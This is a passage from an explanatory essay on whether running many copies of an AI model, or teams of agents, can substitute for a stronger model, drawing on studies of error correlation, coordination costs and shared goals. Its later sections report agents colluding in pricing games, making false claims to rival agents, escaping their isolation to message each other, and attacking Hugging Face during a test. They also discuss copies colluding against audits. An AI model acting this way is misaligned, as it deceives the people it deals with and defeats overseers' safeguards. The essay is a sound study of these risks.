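More copies shrink only the second term. In this test the shared bias made up about 87% of the squared error, so even an infinite number of copies could remove only the other 13%, which would reduce the typical error by about 7%. The measured reduction was about 6%. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the errors partly cancel because some people guess too high and others too low, but if all the copies guess too high, their average is too high as well.

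### How similar the errors are

The correlation between errors is often larger than 0.3. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times each. The correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 depending on the model and prompt, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Different models are less alike, but still far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, making the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been about 94% accurate. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. More sophisticated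 ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall from 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

By the same measure, human annotators were worth 5.8 votes on these questions. That suggests a crowd of people brings more independent judgement than a panel of models, though the test favours people. The right answer was the one most of 100 annotators had chosen, so a defensible reading that the models shared but most people didn't counted as a shared error.

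Better models don't seem to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because two good models that both gave the true answer would be marked wrong in the same way. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that agreement between strong models proves much.

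### Making copies differ

The easiest way to make copies of a model answer differently is to raise the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. This can produce a rare right answer for a checker to find, but it doesn't remove a misunderstanding stored in the weights. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which neither changing the temperature nor using new prompts fixed the sameness of one model's output. Training can make this sameness worse. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for correct answers can raise its success on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve in 256 attempts. Developers who plan to run many attempts and check them may therefore want a different model from those who need a single good answer.

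Giving copies different information works somewhat better. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), one model identified the role of speakers at city council meetings from three different sets of examples and context. Its accuracy was between 84.7% and 86.7%. A vote among the three versions reached 87.7%, one point above the best version, with three times the work. Copies that gather new evidence should do better than copies that look at the same evidence differently, because a measurement from a second laboratory doesn't depend on the model's weights. But someone has to supply that measurement, so running extra copies isn't enough.

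Operators can also mix models. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, using different families raises the ceiling from about 1.9 independent votes to 2.9. The full panel of 21 judges was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though it beat every individual member.

Mixing in weaker models can also lower accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which made their mistake look like a consensus. Fortuna and Bertalanič's mixed groups did not beat their best member on questions with a definite answer.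 On numerical estimates, however, a group of five small models beat each of its members, presumably because the models were biased in different directions.

### Can quantity replace quality?

The best-known argument that more time can't make up for a lack of ability comes from the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. In the formula, p is zero for a dog trying to prove a theorem, so neither more time nor more dogs would help.

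This example shows that some minds can't do some tasks, however fast they run and however many of them there are. We can infer little from it about a system that already matches a skilled person, which is where the argument for surpassing humans starts. Human researchers sometimes make great discoveries, so p is above zero for a copy of equal ability on at least some of the same problems. People also write down partial results for others to build on, which a dog can't do. The example is a stronger objection for problems beyond any human mind, but nobody knows which problems those are.

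A chess game in 1999 tested whether a large group of people could beat one stronger player. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. The team had a day for each move, suggestions from four strong young players and a public forum for sharing analysis. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and found the game extremely demanding.

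The World played far better than its typical member could have done alone, so a well-organised group can make up for a lot of individual weakness. But much of its strength came from a few serious analysts, above all Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, whose recommendations many voters followed. The game is therefore better evidence for the value of spreading good analysis than for the value of counting votes. A single loss also doesn't show that many weaker players must lose to a stronger one. The participants had different ideas about the position, so a team of 50,000 identical copies might have gained much less.

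On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, repeated attempts have matched a better model in one comparison but not in another. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems in a single run, more than the 13 that all earlier runs of all models had solved between them. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38%, the same as the record score of GPT-5.4 Pro, a version that uses more computing power on each answer. Ten attempts therefore made up for a modest difference in quality. This result overstates the practical benefit of repeated attempts, however, because Epoch AI counted a problem as solved if any of the ten answers was right, and a user without the answer key would still have had to choose among them. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, but that doesn't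 affect the comparisons.

The futurist Ramez Naam concludes from experiments with groups of agents that adding agents mostly speeds up work and does much less to solve harder problems. He points out that if output grew with the tenth root of the number of agents, doubling it would take 1,024 times as many agents. His scepticism fits the evidence on voting and averaging well, but is less convincing for problems with a reliable checker, where ten times as many attempts let a model solve problems on which each attempt is a tenth as likely to succeed.

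Bostrom claims that each form of superintelligence could in time produce the others, so copies of a model might get past the limits on what more copies can achieve by building a better model. Each attempt at this task also has some chance of success, and researchers can partly check the result by training a model with each new idea and testing whether it performs better. This makes the claim plausible, but it leaves open how many ideas the copies would have to try. Each test also takes computing power and time, and can miss faults that appear only in use.

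## What is gained by dividing one task among many agents

When a thousand copies attempt a problem separately, they repeat much of each other's work, and a copy that finds a useful idea can't pass it to the rest. To avoid this, an agent group divides the task and lets its members use one another's results. A group might reach the same result sooner than one agent would, or reach a result that one agent never would. The second possibility matters more here, because it would mean that adding agents can partly substitute for making each agent more capable.

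### How a group works

Most groups go through four steps, often several times.

1. An agent or a person splits the task into parts. For a new program, these might be reading files, storing data and drawing the screen.
2. Each part goes to an agent, with the instructions and files it needs.
3. The agents work at the same time, each with its own text in memory, and exchange messages or leave notes in shared files.
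4. One or more agents merge the results, test whether they work together and send faulty parts back.

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, had a lead agent split the task, start the workers, assign each a subtask, collect their reports and merge the results. Each worker saw only its own subtask and, in most of the tests, could not exchange messages with anyone until it had finished.

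Other groups of agents have no lead. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave each agent its own workspace and access to a forum where any agent could post or read at any time. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, used a shared log. To prevent duplication, each agent had to claim a numbered slot before starting and declare an approach that differed from those already claimed. They also instructed agents to adopt another agent's approach only after it had produced a clearly better result, and even then to keep some variation of their own.

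Agents that divide a task can also divide the reading, so ten agents can hold ten times as much text as one, although none of them sees all of it. This seems to help when the useful information is hard to find. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes experiments in which researchers corrupted the input text. Teams beat a single agent when the corruption was heavy, and they gained more when the underlying model was weak.

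### What coordination costs

Some steps of a task have to be done in order, so Amdahl's law limits the speedup from adding agents, just as it limits the speedup from a faster processor. Dividing the task also adds waiting, because the agents can't start until someone has split it, and the task isn't finished until someone has merged the parts.

A second drawback is that the agents must exchange messages. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 pairs for ten agents, 4,950 for a hundred and about 50 million for ten thousand. A shared board replaces the exchanges between pairs, but it can soon grow too large for one agent to hold at once.

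A manager cuts the number of links to one per worker, but then has to read every report. Large organisations solve this with layers of managers. With ten subordinates to each manager, 10,000 workers need 1,111 managers in four layers, and one worker's discovery reaches a distant colleague only after several managers have summarised it in turn.

Agents also duplicate work. If 20 agents each choose at random among 20 promising approaches, they will try only about 13 of them on average. Copies of one model would probably do worse, because they tend to favour the same approaches. For this reason, Park and colleagues made agents claim their approaches in advance.

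Merging gets harder as the number of parts grows. One agent may write a function that returns a distance in metres while another writes code that expects feet, and each part will pass its own tests. If each pair of parts has a 1% chance of clashing in this way, five parts (10 pairs) will have an average of 0.1 clashes, and twenty parts (190 pairs) will have 1.9. Similarly, Samway and colleagues found that results stopped improving when the lead had more than four workers writing code, because the workers spread the program over more files that the lead then had to fit together.

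Better communication would remove only some of these failures. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for groups of agents, perfect communication raised the success rate from 52% to 60%, eliminating about a sixth of the failures. *AgentWorld* attributes many of the remaining failures to the difficulty of planning far ahead and allocating resources.

### The parallelisation exponent

Economists summarise all such losses in a single number, the parallelisation exponent λ. They assume that n workers on one task do as much as

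n^λ

workers would if nobody got in anyone else's way. If λ is 1, nothing is lost. If λ is 0, extra workers contribute nothing. A job that takes one agent a time T then takes the group T/n^λ, and the total number of agent-hours grows by a factor of n^(1 − λ).

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. He considers this close to economists' estimates for human teams. The table shows what the two ends of his range imply.

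| Agents | Effective number at λ = 0.5 | Agent-hours used, against one agent | Effective number at λ = 0.7 | Agent-hours used, against one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 times | 5.0 | 2.0 times |
| 100 | 10 | 10 times | 25 | 4.0 times |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32 times | 126 | 7.9 times |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 times | 631 | 16 times |

At λ = 0.5, a hundred agents do the work of ten. They finish in a tenth of the time one agent would take, but use ten times as much computation in total. This can still be worthwhile if the answer is urgent or the agents are cheap to run.

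The exponent can be calculated from two timings. If one agent takes T₁ and n agents take Tₙ, then λ = ln(T₁/Tₙ)/ln n. For a group of ten, λ is 0.48 if the group finishes in a third of the time, 0.6 if it takes a quarter and 0.7 if it takes a fifth, so modest differences between tasks can cover Ord's whole range. The range matters little for ten agents, but for ten thousand the top of the range gives six times as much effective labour as the bottom.

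λ may not stay the same as a group grows. If each added agent has more to read and more to clash with, λ measured on ten agents will be too optimistic for a thousand. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger groups fits a logarithmic curve, or something flatter. On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points to the score. But he is looking at how well groups solve hard problems, while λ describes how much work they get through, so the two are compatible.

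Training could raise λ. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, says earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone and did badly when messages from other agents interrupted them. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now trains some models among other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach objectives together. Ord's figure therefore describes one generation of models and is unlikely to be a permanent limit.

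The exponent λ also can't describe the gain from adding a second agent to a task that one agent can't finish at all, because T₁ is then infinite.

### Whether groups finish sooner

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which Understanding AI describes from the model's system card, are the best evidence that large groups mainly save time. Going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement, and adding more brought much smaller gains. When Anthropic gave the groups two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but on these tasks the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

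An older result from Anthropic suggests that the improvement in quality can be small. On BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests finding obscure facts on the web, the best setup with a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent scored 83.7%, and a group of agents scored 86.6%.

Some groups of agents are slower than a single agent but produce better results. Samway and colleagues used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent gets a working program and its documentation but not its code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, usually a lead with four or five workers, scored higher than one agent but cost three to seven times as much. When the lead waited for each worker to report before continuing, the team took about three and a half times as long as the single agent. When the lead kept working in the meantime, the team took 1.4 to 3.1 times as long, depending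 on its instructions. With brief instructions, the faster arrangement lost about six points, because the lead often acted on partial results or ended the task while workers were still busy.

A team that takes longer than one agent has a negative λ, so the exponent describes this result poorly. The team did more work, making between 44 and 140 tool calls per task, against about 20 for the agent working alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra work, which a single agent could also do if it didn't stop so early. The gains were largest on the easier tasks, which fits that explanation.

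In the robot searches in *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), cooperation made success more likely but took longer than working separately. A team of three agents met the target in 39 of 40 searches, compared with 32 for a single agent and 31 for the best of three separate agents. The three separate agents were the quickest, with a median of about four and a half minutes, compared with seven for the team.

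The common view that dividing a task among agents saves time but has drawbacks holds for Anthropic's tests, though it isn't a general rule. A group saves time when the parts are large compared with the effort of splitting and merging them, and when the agents can work at the same time.

### Results that separate agents didn't reach

A fair test of whether cooperation helps should compare a group of cooperating agents with the best result from the same number of agents working alone. Park and colleagues made this comparison on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules players must work out by playing. Each game has six to ten levels. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same allowance of moves.

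| | Games solved by a team | Games solved by the best of as many separate agents | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| Five agents | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

The results behind these averages were uneven. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at all. On one of them, 64 separate attempts all failed, but teams of five succeeded in 65% of their 20 runs. Luck can't account for most of this difference. Even if a single agent's true chance of success had been 4.7%, in which case 64 straight failures would happen about one time in twenty, at least one of five separate agents would have succeeded in only about 21% of runs.

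A simple model explains why sharing helps so much on a task of this kind. Suppose a game has L levels and an agent gets past each level with probability q. An agent on its own finishes with probability qᴸ, so the chance that at least one of k separate agents finishes is

1 − (1 − qᴸ)ᵏ

Now suppose that as soon as one agent solves a level, it tells the others how. The group gets past a level if any of its members does, so its chance of finishing is

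(1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)ᴸ

With eight levels and a 50% chance at each, five agents succeed 1.9% of the time working separately and 78% of the time working as a group. Matching the group would take about 380 separate agents. With only one level, sharing adds nothing. The measured advantage was much smaller than in the model, as one would expect when explanations take effort and agents don't always follow them.

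The model depends on agents being able to recognise progress. In the games, reaching the next level is unmistakable progress. Park and colleagues also tried Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computing tasks on which the available feedback doesn't reliably show which partial solution is better. Two cooperating agents beat a single attempt on these tasks, but not the better of two separate attempts. Cooperation was also a disadvantage in the games until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens, because the teams had used tokens on coordination and had little yet to share. By the end, teams had used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but separate agents would have needed 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams to match their success.

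The advantage also appeared on tasks closer to research. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours trying to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. The best team's program took 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best program by a person and 3,160 for the best from agents working separately. The team combined improvements that different members had found, including ideas from failed approaches.

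Wang and colleagues found similar gains with a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 12 tasks that ranged from geophysics to formal proofs. Each agent had 12 hours and a program that scored its work. On eight of the tasks, an average team of ten outscored the best of ten separate agents. The most striking gain was on a task to write a proof of a theorem in a form that a computer can check. None of a hundred separate agents scored above 19 points out of 100, while the best of ten teams scored 55.

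Reasoning tasks provide some evidence of this as well. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) compared a team with a hypothetical selector that picks a correct answer whenever any member has one. A team that only chose among its members' answers could never beat this selector. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the team scored 71.2%, 13.4 points above the selector. So some correct answers came from combining attempts that were all wrong on their own.

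### How large a group should be

Although sharing helps, several small teams can do better than one large one. On four of their tasks, Wang and colleagues compared a hundred agents working without communication, one team of 100, and several team sizes in between, keeping the best result each time. Ten teams of ten beat the single large team on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%. The large team's results got worse as it grew from 64 agents to 100, and on two tasks it scored below the best of the hundred separate agents.

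Their explanation treats each team, or each separate agent, as one draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N draws is

μ + σa

where a is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On a task that involved classifying the points of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. The best of a hundred should therefore score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1. That predicts a gain of 13%, and the measured gain was 17%. A single team of 100 gets only one draw, so it has to rely entirely on a higher average.

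The formula correctly predicted whether teams would win on nine of the 12 tasks. It predicts poorly when many attempts fail completely or when scores cluster just below a maximum. The results for large teams come from fewer runs than the rest, between one and five for each size. In the largest teams, the forum's index showed only the newest posts and those an agent hadn't read, so a better forum might have improved their results.

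Copying within the group is probably part of the problem. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying makes a small team effective, but in a large one it can draw almost everyone into the same approach before anyone has explored the others.

Larger groups can also fail by splitting. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), from NTT Research and Harvard, describes a game in which each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag. Pairs of agents then exchange guesses, and the group tries to name the country. A piece with white next to red could belong to France or Peru, so the agents need one another's evidence. With GPT-4o agents, accuracy rose with group size up to 16 and then fell. Large groups were less likely than small ones to agree on a wrong country, but they more often ended in two camps, one favoring the right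 country and the other a plausible rival.

The number 16 may not hold for other groups. GPT-4o is an old model, and each agent in the game could remember only the last eight messages, a small sample of a group of 64. Results also depended on the instructions. In a version in which every agent saw all the others' guesses, telling agents how to weigh them raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about deployed systems from the game, but they point to a real case of a false belief spreading in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. A few agents had wrongly concluded that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify certain solutions, and the belief spread through the agents' message board.

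Whether a group should have a manager depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an agent that assigned all the work, the managed teams did worse than both flat teams and separate agents on the three tasks they compared. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68, while the average flat team scored 77. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of one another's discoveries only through it. Samway and colleagues got good results with a lead agent, but their agents had to produce a single program whose parts fit together. Wang and colleagues mostly set tasks in which each agent could improve its own complete solution. The manager's ability also matters. In the flag game, replacing a GPT-4o manager with GPT-5.4 raised accuracy from about 48% to 57% with the same observers.

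What the workers do can matter more than how many there are. Samway and colleagues found that limiting workers to exploring the original program and helping to plan gave as good a result as having them also write and test code, and halved the cost. Exploration is easy to divide because one worker can try out a program's options while another studies its error messages. Cheaper models can also do this work. A team with Sol as the lead and the much cheaper Luna as planners kept 47.5% of an all-Sol team's improvement for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna agents wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone. The advantage of planning is specific to this task, though. On another benchmark, where the agents received the program's layout in advance, extra workers were most useful for writing code.

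### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known attempt to divide a single intellectual task among agents is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether solutions to the equations that describe how fluids move always stay smooth in three dimensions or can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents, working in parallel for 88 hours, had solved it.

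The announcement doesn't establish that the solution is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, considers a solution only after it has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The institute can't award the prize before autumn 2028, though specialists may well reach a firm view much earlier.

Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours add up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. If the proof is right, Ord's values of λ suggest that a thousand agents would have needed 12 to 18 days to find it instead of less than four, and a single agent between one and six years. These estimates apply a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol to a stronger, unreleased model, and they assume that one agent would eventually have found the proof.

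Brown gives the group little credit. He said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are so expensive. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, adding that the company had trained a very powerful model. His view carries some weight because he works on groups of agents and so had a reason to claim more for them, although OpenAI also benefits from advertising its model. But percentages are a poor way to divide the credit here, because a weaker model might have failed with any number of agents, and a single agent using the strong model might have taken years, in which case getting the result within a week depended on both. Brown's remark does show that he thinks a better model would be harder to replace than a bigger group.

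The company Cursor had a more modest result when it used a group of agents to build a web browser from scratch. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, calls the browser a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. The same system struggled to write a Rust version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from SQLite's documentation alone. A browser has thousands of parts that must work together, and no checker can certify the whole browser as Lean can certify a proof.

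### Sooner or further

The evidence so far suggests that using several agents saves time on some tasks and improves the results on others. When one agent can already finish the job, extra agents mostly change how long it takes, and beyond about ten they barely improve the result. On long tasks where agents can check their progress, small groups reach results that the same model working alone doesn't reach, even when it has dozens of attempts.

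A single agent could in principle try a group's approaches in turn, but present agents don't work that way. Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) observe in *SwarmResearch* that coding agents left to run for a long time tend to settle on one broad approach and make small changes to it, leaving better ones unexplored. They suspect that the growing amount of text in a single agent's memory is part of the cause. On the network task, Wang and colleagues found that doubling a single agent's time from six hours to twelve raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7 points. Two cooperating agents working six hours each, the same total agent time, raised the average by 5.4 points, although some of that gain comes from having two attempts to choose between.

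Much of the benefit of using groups may therefore come from making up for the weaknesses of single agents over long periods. If developers build agents that can drop a failing approach and keep good notes, groups' advantage in quality could shrink, leaving mainly the time saved. That advantage could also grow if agents' ability to cooperate improves faster than their ability to work alone.

Groups can already make up for some difference in quality between models. Eight teams of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and on the formal proof they scored 52 points against 48. At equal cost, teams of the small model beat the large one on four of eight tasks. Groups have had less success making up for larger differences. On most of the ARC-AGI-3 games, every team of Sonnet 4.6 agents failed, while Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now easily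 do well on the benchmark.

The size of the groups that worked best is probably the most important finding for the argument from numbers. An operator who puts a million digital workers on one problem gets much less than a million workers' worth of progress. Splitting them into ten thousand groups of a hundred, or a hundred thousand groups of ten, would lose far less to coordination, but it helps only if there are that many problems worth working on or a reliable way to pick the best of many answers to the same problem.

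## Whether copies would pursue the same goal

In most of the experiments on agent groups, researchers gave every member the same task and the same measure of success. The argument that AI will surpass humans depends on agents continuing to share goals in much larger groups and over longer periods. In the passage on AI Impacts, Bostrom says human groups are inefficient because their members almost never want exactly the same thing, and that this won't change unless someone can make people docile on a large scale with drugs or genetic selection. His copy clan avoids this problem only because he defines it as a group whose members share a goal, and copying a program may not produce such a group.

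### What conflicts of interest cost

Suppose an extra hour of work by a saleswoman would earn her company $100, and she would work it for anything over $30. On a fixed salary she goes home, although both would be better off if she stayed for a payment between those amounts. A 40% commission would persuade her to stay, but it might also tempt her to sell customers things they will later return. The company therefore pays someone to check her sales and a lawyer to define what counts as a sale. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, using "agent" in the older sense of a person who acts for someone else.

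In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), the cryptographer Wei Dai argues that costs of this kind eventually stop companies from growing, because they rise faster than the number of employees until they cancel out the benefits of size. If every worker were an AI that tried to do what the chief executive intended, nearly all the costs caused by differing values would disappear. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy. He expects some countries to try this to outcompete the rest.

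A shared goal would remove some costs much more completely than others.

| What a company pays for | Why it needs this with human staff | What copies with one goal would save |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses and commissions | Effort costs the worker something | Nearly all of it |
| Interviews and credentials | Applicants know their abilities better than employers do | Most of it, since one set of tests covers every copy |
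| Audits and supervision | Staff may cheat or make honest mistakes | Only the part aimed at cheating |
| Internal budgets | Departments compete for resources | The haggling, but not the work of finding out who needs what |
| Meetings and reports | Each person knows different things | Very little |

Copies therefore still pay most of the costs of splitting and merging work, even if they agree completely about what the work is for.

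The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar case in *What fully automated firms will look like*, where copies of one manager replace a company's whole middle management. He relies on the economist Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because dealing with outsiders is costly, which implies that cheaper internal dealings lead to bigger companies. Patel gives his picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He also expects the conflict of interest between managers and shareholders to get worse, because the AI managers would know almost everything about the company while its shareholders would know as little as they do now.

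### Superorganisms

Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition could produce unified groups of copies even if nobody set out to build them. He calls such a group a superorganism, meaning a group of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

1. An operator can save an upload's state when it is rested and working at its best, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour.
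2. The operator can also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the most successful ones and delete the others.
3. Both methods require uploads that accept deletion. Uploads that care mainly about their own survival would try to escape.
4. Competition drives an upload's pay down to the cost of its hardware. If that is $1 an hour, a family of copies that produces 20% more can offer $1.20, and the others can no longer afford to run.
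5. Families that accept deletion therefore take over any unregulated market.

Shulman also explains how an operator could keep the copies loyal. The operator would test one saved state exhaustively, make as many copies as it needed, and replace each copy with a fresh one before experience changed its values. He points out that a government could staff its police and army this way, which might help enforce treaties or make a dictatorship permanent.

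In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent programs in general. It applies only partly to language models. They don't get tired, so there is less to gain from saving one at its best. But operators already end copies' sessions all the time, so they don't have to wait for evolution to produce workers that accept being ended.

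Shulman builds on Hanson's work on uploads, but Hanson was unconvinced by his argument. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that evolution and human organisations achieve strong loyalty in small units, such as a team, but much less in large ones, such as a nation. He argues that creatures with identical values can still coordinate badly, and that property rights and contracts already provide most of the gains Shulman describes. For example, an upload could agree before copying that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its way. Hanson grants that copies with the same training would coordinate a bit better than strangers, but sees no reason to expect this to extend to a whole civilisation.

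His historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because no nation could copy its most loyal citizens. His point about contracts is stronger, because if ordinary rules can get copies with separate interests to work together, a shared goal adds less than Shulman supposes.

### The same weights, different aims

Two copies with identically worded goals can still be rivals. Suppose they share 100 hours of computing time, and each could use all of it. Copy A's task would earn their company $500 and copy B's $800. If both want the company to make money, they only need to compare figures to agree that B should have the time. If each wants "my task" to succeed, the phrase refers to a different task in each copy, and A has a reason to claim that its task is worth $900. The company then has to check A's claim, which is part of the work that copying was supposed to remove. A goal of maximising "my reward"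 causes the same problem.

Ordinary training could easily produce a model that cares about its own attempt at a task, because developers often reward a model for the result of a single attempt. Such a model will usually score as well as one that cares about what its users want, so developers can't tell from the scores alone which one they have.

Shulman noticed a version of this problem. An upload who cares only about her own future selves, and is about to become two copies, cares about both equally. After the split, each copy will care only about its own future, so she would want to change them to care about each other. A developer can do the same with an AI system, but the copies will then have a different goal from the original.

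Instructions and experience also make copies diverge. One copy may negotiate for a buyer and another for the seller, and both customers would be right to object if the copies put their loyalty to each other first. Later training may prepare one copy for sales and another for auditing. Operators can undo the effects of experience by restarting from the saved weights, but they also lose what the copy learned on the job. Hanson raises this objection to Shulman's plan, arguing that the single version that does best across all jobs may be much worse at each job than a copy that has adapted to it.

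### Ngo and Wei Dai

Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, compares a large group of AGIs, perhaps copies of one system, with a single AGI that can do as much intellectual work as the group. He thinks the group would probably pursue goals less single-mindedly, because its members' goals may pull in different directions. In his picture, training shapes each member separately, and members cooperate when it suits their own incentives. He adds that competition between members might push all of them towards dangerous behaviour, which developers would find hard to correct because it is hard to tell which members deserve credit or blame for a joint result. For example, if one agent's attempts to learn a new skill get in the others' way, the group's reward falls and the agent learns to stop trying.

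In the comments, Dai argued that most kinds of AGI are probably unsafe whether or not they pursue goals single-mindedly, so making them less single-minded doesn't make them safer. Ngo replied that the main arguments for danger depend on single-mindedness, and that many of Dai's other arguments had received too little scrutiny to deserve much confidence. Dai answered that civilisation's capacity to damage itself has grown with its power, so expecting great danger from the most powerful technology yet only extends that trend.

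In response to Dai's claim about economies of scale, Ngo expected AGIs to differ so much in intelligence that differences in coordination costs would hardly matter. He thought people would refuse to give one AGI all their resources unless they knew its aims matched theirs, and that aligning every copy with one person would effectively make that person a dictator. He also doubted that economic competition would remain intense once resources were abundant.

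Ngo's point about intelligence is reasonable as a forecast, but it matters little when the rival systems are equally capable. In that case, coordination could well decide which of them wins. His other points concern whether people would allow such a company, not how efficient it would be. Dai assumes that developers have already aligned every copy with the same person, whereas the members of Ngo's group may each have picked up goals of their own. Copying the weights doesn't determine whether a developer gets aligned copies or copies with their own goals.

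### Cheating and colluding

Copies with separate goals may cooperate anyway, because they tend to think alike. Suppose two copies each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and its victim 0. If a copy expects the other to make the same choice with probability r, its expected score is 3r from cooperating and r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r, from cheating. Cooperating is better when r is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies with the same instructions might well exceed that. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality" in 1983. Critics object that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that cheating scores higher whatever the other player does.

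*Agent Risks and Oversight*, from the newsletter MINT Research, describes a 2026 study in which Zeyuan Li of MIT and colleagues analysed 2,583 emails between AI agents running rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Each agent was instructed to run its own business profitably. The study is an imperfect test of copies because the agents were usually four different models. An AI judge, with help from the simulator's records, classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. About 65% of these contained false claims, and about 21% involved collusion. On average, a model's profit fell from $3,076 when it traded alone to $1,447 when it had rivals.

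The study found much larger differences between successive versions of one company's models than between the companies' averages. A common origin therefore does not reliably predict how honestly two systems will deal with each other, at least once their training has diverged.

Agents can also cooperate against their owners' wishes. MINT Research reports that in a pricing game run by Anthropic, with three to eight agents in each experiment, the agents began colluding almost immediately. A company that asks several copies for competing bids, or has one copy audit another, needs the copies to be willing to act against each other, and this safeguard may fail if they form a clan.

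### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The largest body of evidence on how copies treat one another comes from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI gave each agent its own task in a cybersecurity test and meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Of the 1,196 agents in their main set of transcripts, 1,074 were copies of one internal research model and 122 were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

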